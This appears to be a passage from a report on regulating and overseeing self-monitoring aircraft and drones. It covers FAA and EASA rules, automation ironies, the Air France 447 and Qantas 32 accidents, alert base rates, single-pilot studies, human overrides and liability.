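The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles but no equivalent of EASA's numbered objectives. It distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which changes in service, and favours introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses. It also advises against personifying AI and treats it as a tool for which people remain responsible, whereas EASA's documents describe level 2 systems as future teammates that negotiate with a pilot. This difference affects design because EASA's HF-08 requires an ability to argue, which a tool does not need.

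In June 2026, the FAA and EASA said that regular leadership reviews would track certification pathways and flight deck automation (Ryan, 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*). The reviews may bring the agencies' requirements closer together, but they don't create new ones.

American drone rules rely less on onboard monitors. Part 107 of 14 CFR covers most non-recreational flights by drones under 55 pounds. It generally requires the remote pilot or an observer to keep the drone in sight, so a person does much of the monitoring. The pilot must also check before take-off that the control link works. Part 89 explicitly requires self-monitoring, but only of the equipment that broadcasts a drone's identity by radio. A drone with standard remote identification must test that equipment before take-off, stay on the ground if it does not work, and alert the pilot if it fails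 in flight.

Larger or more ambitious operations have needed individual approval. The FAA wrote criteria specifically for Matternet's M2 delivery drone, which it certified in 2022. The drone must monitor and transmit all the information needed for safe flight, including the state of its batteries and motors, its position and the quality of its signals. If it loses the control link, it must automatically carry out a planned manoeuvre, such as landing or loitering.

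In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of general rules for drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. Manufacturers would declare that their drones meet accepted industry standards instead of obtaining a traditional type certificate. Those standards would largely determine how well the drones have to monitor themselves.

### The missing process standard

Both regulators expect industry to supply much of the method for certifying learned components. SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for aviation products that use AI. EASA plans to use industry standards like this one to complete its suggestions for how applicants can meet its objectives. The draft was in open consultation in 2025, according to *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026). Once regulators accept it, it could do for learned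 components what DO-178C does for ordinary software. Until then, each applicant has to agree on a method with the regulator.

### Which texts bind

Some of these texts can become binding for a particular aircraft even though they are not law. European certification specifications become binding when EASA includes them in the agreed requirements for a design. EASA can also write special conditions for a single project, and it reports that it is already applying its first two concept papers this way. An objective such as EXP-05 can therefore be compulsory for a manufacturer's aircraft years before any general rule contains it.

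| Text | Status in December 2026 | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| 14 CFR 25.1302, 25.1309 and 25.1322 | In force | Yes, for large aeroplanes |
| The matching CS-25 specifications | In force | Yes, once part of a design's agreed requirements |
| Special conditions and the M2 criteria | Issued case by case | Yes, for that design |
| 14 CFR Parts 89 and 107 | In force | Yes, for the drones they cover |
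| AI Act, Article 108 | In force | Yes, for those who write EU aviation rules |
| ARP4754B, ARP4761A and DO-178C | Published | No, but regulators accept them as a way to comply |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Published March 2024 | No, unless a special condition applies it |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | No |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft; comments closed in August 2026 | No |
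| FAA AI roadmap | Published 2024 | No |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft; open consultation in 2025 | No |

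## Human oversight of aircraft that assess themselves

On most aircraft, a person still has final authority but judges the aircraft's condition largely from its own reports. If the aircraft wrongly reports that it is healthy, the overseer has no reason to step in, so the same error defeats both the automatic safeguard and the human one.

Pilots on board can look out of the window, feel a vibration or smell smoke, which gives them some evidence independent of the aircraft's own reports. A remote operator often has only the data the aircraft transmits.

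### From a fault to a human response

Suppose a cargo drone is using a camera to land, and its neural network mistakes a taxiway for the runway one minute before touchdown. To prevent the landing, the remote operator must get the drone climbing at least 10 seconds before touchdown, which leaves 50 seconds. The times below are illustrative.

| Step | What has to happen | Time | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
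| Detection | A monitor finds that the camera position disagrees with GPS | 4 seconds | GPS has failed, or the difference is below the threshold |
| Alert | The operator notices the message | 3 seconds | The operator is busy, or ignores a message that is usually false |
| Understanding | The operator works out that the drone is lined up with a taxiway | 15 seconds | The message gives an effect, such as "landing mode degraded", without the cause |
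| Decision | The operator chooses to abandon the landing | 5 seconds | The operator trusts the landing system more than the alert |
| Action | The command reaches the drone, which starts to climb | 3 seconds | The radio link drops, or the drone is in a mode that rejects the command |

The steps take 30 seconds, so the operator has 20 to spare. If the operator first spends 25 seconds on another aircraft, the command comes too late.

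If each step works 95% of the time, the sequence works 77% of the time. The three combined image monitors in the study by Dario and colleagues missed 52% of errors. With a monitor like that, the sequence would work 39% of the time, or 48% if the operator and radio link were perfect. To do better, the operator needs a source of information that doesn't depend on the monitor, such as a camera at the airport.

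### Why most alerts can be false

Even a sensitive monitor can produce mostly false alerts when faults are rare. If *p* is the share of flights with a fault, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate on healthy flights, the probability that an alert is true is

*pd*/(*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose one flight in 10,000 has a fault, and the monitor catches 99% of faults. The table gives the results for a million flights, 100 of which have a fault.

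| False alarm rate per healthy flight | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 0.98% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 50% |

If a monitor gives a false alert on 1% of healthy flights, a pilot who flies 500 times a year would get about five false alerts a year and a true one about every 20 years. Fewer than one alert in 100 would be true, and the pilot would learn from experience to ignore them. Catching every fault would hardly change that ratio, because the false alerts come from the healthy flights.

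Ignoring an alert could still be a bad decision. There are about 101 false alerts for each true one, so responding is worthwhile if missing a real fault would do more than 101 times as much harm as responding needlessly. A diversion does far less harm than a crash, and a quick look at another instrument does almost none.

If a second check with the same error rates agreed with the first, the probability of a fault would rise from 1% to about 50%, provided the two checks give false alarms independently. A display that lets the pilot compare the alert with separate data is therefore more useful than one that repeats the alert more loudly.

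### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the classic account of how automation affects its human supervisors, is mainly about industrial plants but takes some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge argues that designers automate tasks because they consider people unreliable, then give people the tasks they could not work out how to automate. This leaves people to monitor the system and take over when it fails.

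Taking over requires skills that the operator no longer practises. Without practice, even an expert loses the fine timing needed for manual control, and may overcorrect and make the system oscillate. It is then hard to tell whether the machine is malfunctioning or the operator has misjudged a correction. Yet operators usually have to take over when something is already wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual.

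Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. An operator also needs to understand what the system is doing now, which takes time. Bainbridge notes that workers in manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. A pilot has no such time to prepare when the autopilot disconnects.

Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even motivated people could not watch a display closely for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. The system therefore needs an automatic alarm, but then someone must notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without paying attention to them.

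Bainbridge's argument applies most directly to self-assessing aircraft whose computers make better decisions than their human supervisors. If the computer weighs more factors, and does so faster, nobody can check its decisions in real time. The supervisor can only judge whether they seem acceptable, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task". Automation can also hide a failure by compensating for it until control is nearly lost, as when an autopilot holds more and more aileron against a growing imbalance.

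Bainbridge's remedies include regular manual practice, simulator training in general strategies, and computers that make decisions using methods an operator can follow, even if those methods are less efficient. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training because they get the least practice.

The paper argues from other people's experiments and does not measure how large these effects are in aviation, but its questions have lasted. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, reviewed three fields to assess how well designers had dealt with those questions.

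### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were at the controls. According to the final report by the French investigators, the BEA, ice crystals probably blocked the pitot tubes. The airspeed on the left display dropped from about 275 knots to 60. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched to alternate law, which removed the stall protection.

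The pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed. It stalled, then hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

The flight control computers had a check for blocked pitot tubes, and it worked. But the crew received messages only about the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change of control law, and none about the computers rejecting the airspeeds. The messages also replaced one another quickly as their priorities changed. The airspeed on the left display was wrong for only 29 seconds. The pilots realised they had lost the speeds but never began the procedure for unreliable airspeed.

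| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What the crew saw or heard | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Autopilot off, then alternate law | The measured airspeeds were false |
| 42 seconds | Guidance bars reappeared and called for a climb | The aircraft was close to a stall |
| 46 seconds | A continuous stall warning began | The warning was correct |
| About 1 minute 40 seconds | The stall warning stopped | The aircraft was deeply stalled |
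| About 2 minutes 15 seconds | The warning returned after the pilot lowered the nose | Lowering the nose was the right response |

The guidance bars are part of the flight director, which shows a pilot how to move the nose to follow the selected path. They had disappeared with the airspeed data and then returned without any action by the crew, whereas the autopilot would have stayed off until a pilot pressed a button. Before the failure the bars had guided the aircraft along its cruising altitude, but they returned in a different mode and indicated a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. A small label on the display showed the mode change, but neither pilot mentioned it.

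This is mode confusion, in which a person acts as if the automation were in one mode when it is in another. The BEA thinks the pilot flying may have followed the bars believing they would keep the aircraft at its cruising level. The bars' return also made them more credible, because it implied that their guidance was valid again.

The crew may have trusted a misleading display and doubted a correct warning at the same time. They never mentioned the stall warning, which sounded continuously for 54 seconds. An altitude alert had already sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before it. Two brief stall warnings at the start may have made the long one seem false, and crews in earlier incidents had also dismissed such warnings. The co-pilots had practised approaches to a stall only at low altitude, where they expected the warning.

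The stall warning stopped when the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, which happened because the aircraft was so deeply stalled. When the pilot lowered the nose, the measured speeds became valid again and the warning returned. A pilot relying on the warning could have concluded that lowering the nose caused the stall. The captain came back to the cockpit just as the warning stopped, and its later starts and stops made the situation harder to diagnose.

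The BEA partly blamed the displays, but it also cited the pilots' control inputs, poor coordination and lack of training in manual flying at high altitude. Still, its analysis shows that the aircraft held information about the cause that could have pointed the crew to the right procedure.

### Qantas 32

The crew of Qantas flight 32 had far more information than they could use quickly. On 4 November 2010, their A380 was climbing out of Singapore with 469 people on board when a turbine disc burst in one of its left engines. The debris damaged about 650 wires, which affected the hydraulics, electrics, brakes, fuel system and flight controls, according to the ATSB's *In-flight uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013).

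The aircraft's monitoring system displayed the procedures in order of priority, and a more urgent one could interrupt the one in progress. Some fuel procedures reappeared after the crew had completed them, because one step reset the fuel computer. The pilots took about 50 minutes to work through the list while the aircraft circled.

About ten minutes after the failure, the pilots began to doubt the monitoring system. The damage was on the left, but a message reported trouble in a hydraulic system powered by the engines on the right. They called up the engine and hydraulic pages, discussed what they saw and decided that the monitoring system was probably working. Airbus later confirmed that every message had reflected a real condition.

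However, the crew did not follow every instruction. They stopped transferring fuel between tanks because they did not know whether the fuel system was intact. They also looked for evidence beyond the cockpit displays. The second officer went into the cabin, where a Qantas pilot travelling as a passenger pointed out a fuel leak in the tail camera video on the entertainment system. The officer then saw the leak directly from the lower deck.

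One of the aircraft's calculations was misleading. When the crew entered nine failed systems and the maximum landing weight of 391 tonnes, the landing software found no safe result. When they entered the actual weight, about 41 tonnes more, it calculated that the aircraft could stop with 100 metres to spare. A heavier aircraft should need more runway, but the software was too conservative at weights below the maximum when several systems had failed. The aircraft stopped about 150 metres from the end of the runway, and nobody was hurt. Airbus later corrected the inconsistency in the software.

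After the aircraft landed, an outside observer also corrected the crew. They had tried to switch off all the engines, and most of the cockpit screens had gone blank. The fire commander told them twice that one engine was still running. Firefighters stopped it with foam about three hours after landing.

Qantas Flight 32 had five pilots in the cockpit because of a training check. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau thought that the usual two would probably have responded in much the same way, though perhaps more slowly. The time available mattered more than the number of pilots. The Qantas aircraft stayed controllable for an hour and three-quarters, so its crew could question the alerts and test them. On Air France 447, the continuous stall warning began within 46 seconds of the autopilot disconnecting.

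### Does showing the machine's reasoning help?

Trust in a system is well calibrated if people rely on it when it is right and not when it is wrong. Too much trust leads them to accept errors, and too little leads them to reject good advice. A display that increases trust can therefore do harm, so an experiment testing one has to include cases where the system is wrong.

In a 2001 simulator study by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder, 27 pilots used a decision aid for ice on the wings or tail. Accurate advice improved their handling of the ice, but with inaccurate advice they did worse than pilots without the aid. Inaccurate advice did the most harm when the display commanded an action instead of describing the aircraft's condition.

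In 2006, John McGuirl and Sarter tested whether pilots could use such an aid better if they were shown its confidence estimates. They told half of 30 pilots only how reliable the aid was overall, which doesn't show whether the current case is a difficult one, and gave the other half a continually updated confidence estimate. The pilots with the updated estimate had fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse a wrong initial decision.

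In 2016, Joseph Mercado and colleagues ran a similar test with people supervising several unmanned vehicles. Software proposed two plans, and the 30 participants chose between them. At the lowest level of transparency, the display showed the basic plans. The next level added the software's reasoning, and the third added its predicted outcomes and their uncertainty. People made better choices and trusted the software more as transparency increased. Neither their reported workload nor their response time rose significantly.

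That null result is encouraging but limited. An experiment that tests the same 30 people under each condition has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation, so it could miss a smaller delay that might still matter in the last seconds of a landing.

In 2022, Koen van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments and found a similar pattern. Transparency generally improved performance and situation awareness without adding to workload. More information does not always help, though. In a simulated convoy task by Julia Wright and colleagues, people accepted fewer bad route suggestions when they could see the software's reasoning, but this benefit disappeared when the display added detail that was hard to interpret.

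An explanation can also create extra work. Bainbridge describes a 1980 experiment in which computer assistance lowered performance because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well. Neither these experiments nor those on machine self-confidence reproduced the noise, surprise and danger of the Air France cockpit, where even a correct and very simple warning had little effect.

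### One pilot in the cockpit

Each pilot in a two-person crew also monitors the other. European rules require two pilots at the controls of all turbojet airliners and of any commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Manufacturers have proposed extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot flies the cruise alone while the other rests. EASA commissioned the Dutch and German aerospace centres to find out whether this could be as safe as flying with two.

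In September 2024, researchers tested the idea in an A350 simulator in Munich over nine days, with a different crew each day. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes two scenarios. In one, a passenger's illness gradually got worse, so the pilot had to judge when to call for help. In the other, two hydraulic systems failed. The resting pilot returned about two minutes after the call but was not allowed to act or join in decisions for 15 minutes, the time set aside to recover from sleep.

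Most crews found that rule difficult to follow, especially when the resting pilot was the captain. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) explains that the rule exists because grogginess after waking can impair thinking for up to 35 minutes and people judge their own recovery poorly. A separate experiment in an A320 simulator found no effect of grogginess on how crews handled an engine fire, but it had few participants and the fire was not what woke the pilot.

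The studies identified two other problems that are directly about self-monitoring:

- **Cross-checking.** In one scenario, a pilot flying alone made a mistake in choosing a diversion airport. The crew corrected it only after the second pilot returned and they went through the decision together. The researchers found no technology or procedure that could fully replace this check.
- **Incapacitation.** A simulation study suggested that a fellow pilot notices incapacitation after about 90 seconds on average. Cameras, eye trackers and heart monitors were less accurate, especially when a pilot was only partly impaired. Software that looks for illogical commands would react late in cruise, when a healthy pilot may have no reason to touch the controls.

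The pilot returning from rest also has to catch up. Rutten and colleagues recommend that the aircraft summarise how its condition changed during the rest period. This would save time, but the returning pilot would then start from the aircraft's own summary, and an error in it could mislead both pilots.

EASA concluded that it could not sufficiently demonstrate that single-pilot operations with current cockpits would be as safe as two-pilot flying. Future cockpits might still meet that standard, but the researchers could not assess the manufacturers' planned support systems because the manufacturers had not given them details. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reported that the agency wanted more research and new technology before recommending single-pilot operations.

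The European Cockpit Association opposes any reduction in the number of pilots and argues that putting economic gains first tends to harm safety. Pilots have an interest in keeping the second seat, and manufacturers have an interest in selling aircraft that need fewer pilots, but the loss of cross-checking between pilots is a problem regardless of these interests. A companion study for EASA examined flights with only one pilot from take-off to landing, when there would be no second pilot to wake.

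### One operator, many aircraft

A drone operator may supervise a whole fleet, which changes the problem from attention to queueing. Suppose each drone sends an alert once every ten flight hours on average, and the operator needs three minutes to deal with each. If alerts arrive at random, the average wait before the operator can start on a new one is

*W* = ρ*s*/(2(1 − ρ)),

where *s* is the handling time and ρ the share of time the operator is busy.

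| Drones in flight | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 10 seconds |
| 100 | 50% | 1.5 minutes |
| 180 | 90% | 13.5 minutes |

The number of drones rises ninefold from the first row to the last, but the wait rises about eightyfold. Planners who consider only the average workload would miss this.

The formula also assumes that alerts are independent. If a storm or a GPS failure affects 20 drones at once, the last one waits 57 minutes for an operator who is normally busy only 10% of the time. Small drones may not have enough battery to wait that long, so each needs a safe automatic response, such as landing at a prepared site.

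Fleet software can rank alerts so that the operator starts with the most urgent, but the ranking depends on each drone's assessment of itself. A drone that underestimates the severity of a fault will be ranked too low, and one that fails to detect the fault won't be on the list at all. Random inspections of drones that report no problems might find some of these missed faults, but would leave the operator less time for known ones.

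### Should people keep a slow override?

The first argument for removing human overrides is that people can respond too slowly. Bainbridge, despite warning about automation, wrote that failures developing within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response. A person who needs 15 seconds to understand a problem can't prevent a crash five seconds away. An override also lets a person cancel a correct recovery.

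Some systems already make decisions without human involvement. Traditionally, a person on the ground has sent the command to end a test missile's flight when it strays. *Building Trust in Autonomous Systems through an Alternative Test Strategy* (Agte, Santos and Marzolf, 2026) describes a system that makes this decision itself, using GPS boundaries and preset rules. In September 2025 the team tested it on a crewed NASA aircraft, where it transmitted the termination signal without ending the flight. It sent the signal correctly when the aircraft crossed a boundary and when the team simulated a loss of GPS.

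The example gives only limited support for automation. Agte and colleagues list the main benefit as savings in size, weight and power rather than faster decisions. Also, ending a flight is an acceptable response for a missile over an empty range, but not for an airliner that has lost GPS.

People who want to keep overrides can point to cases where the automation was wrong. The captain of Lufthansa flight 1829 stopped a descent that false data had caused, and after the 737 MAX accidents Boeing changed MCAS so that pilots can always overcome it. An override can help with a failure that nobody predicted. Better monitors might have prevented both problems, but designers learned from those failures what the monitors should check.

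The balance depends on how often the automation is right. Suppose crews who can override automatic recoveries cancel 5% of the correct ones and 60% of the wrong ones. The table shows the results for 10,000 activations.

| Recoveries that are correct | Correct recoveries cancelled | Wrong recoveries stopped | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 495 | 60 | No override |
| 90% | 450 | 600 | Override |

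If both kinds of mistake do the same harm, the two choices are equally good when about 92% of activations are correct. The base-rate example shows how hard it can be to reach that level. If fewer than one alert in 100 is true, an automatic response that nobody can cancel would be wrong more than 99% of the time. Designers should therefore show that false activations are rare before they remove an override, and a high detection rate is not enough to show that.

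If an aircraft must wait for approval before acting, a slow operator delays every action, but if it acts at once and the operator can cancel, a slow response matters only when the aircraft is wrong. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, for example, pulls up by itself but lets the pilot override it. For dangers that leave only seconds to respond, this arrangement keeps most of the benefits of both automatic action and human control. It does not help if a disoriented pilot cancels a correct recovery.

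### Who answers for a wrong report

American rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft, and the rules for small drones place a similar duty on the remote pilot. If a remote pilot continues a flight because the drone reports a healthy battery, and the battery then fails over a town, the pilot would have to explain the decision, although following the report may have been reasonable.

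Legal responsibility extends beyond the operator. If a wrong report led to a passenger's death on an international flight, the airline would owe compensation under the Montreal Convention, up to a set limit, without proof of fault. The airline or the victims could also bring a claim against the manufacturer over a defective product. The European Union's revised product liability rules, which cover products put on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly include software.

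The Australian Transport Safety Bureau states that its accident investigations do not apportion blame or determine liability. Its report on Qantas 32 traces the burst engine to a wrongly machined oil pipe and to the procedures that let the pipe enter service. These findings are more useful for preventing another accident than a ruling on who should pay.

In the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026), Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong points out that the person formally responsible for an outcome may lack the time, information or technical means to change it. Yi proposes that accountability follow the whole chain of decisions, from the designer who set the system's priorities to the regulator who approved the operation and the supervisor who was expected to step in. Requiring a person to approve every decision would not solve this, since it could create safety risks of its own.

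When a drone wrongly reports that its battery is healthy, assessing the operator's responsibility would mean asking what the operator could have known. If the display also showed a falling voltage and there were ten minutes in which to land, the operator had a real chance to catch the error. If the display showed only "battery healthy", the company that designed the monitor and the company that chose to rely on it should answer for the error. Investigators need a record of the battery's raw measurements as well as the message, because they cannot detect the error from the message alone.
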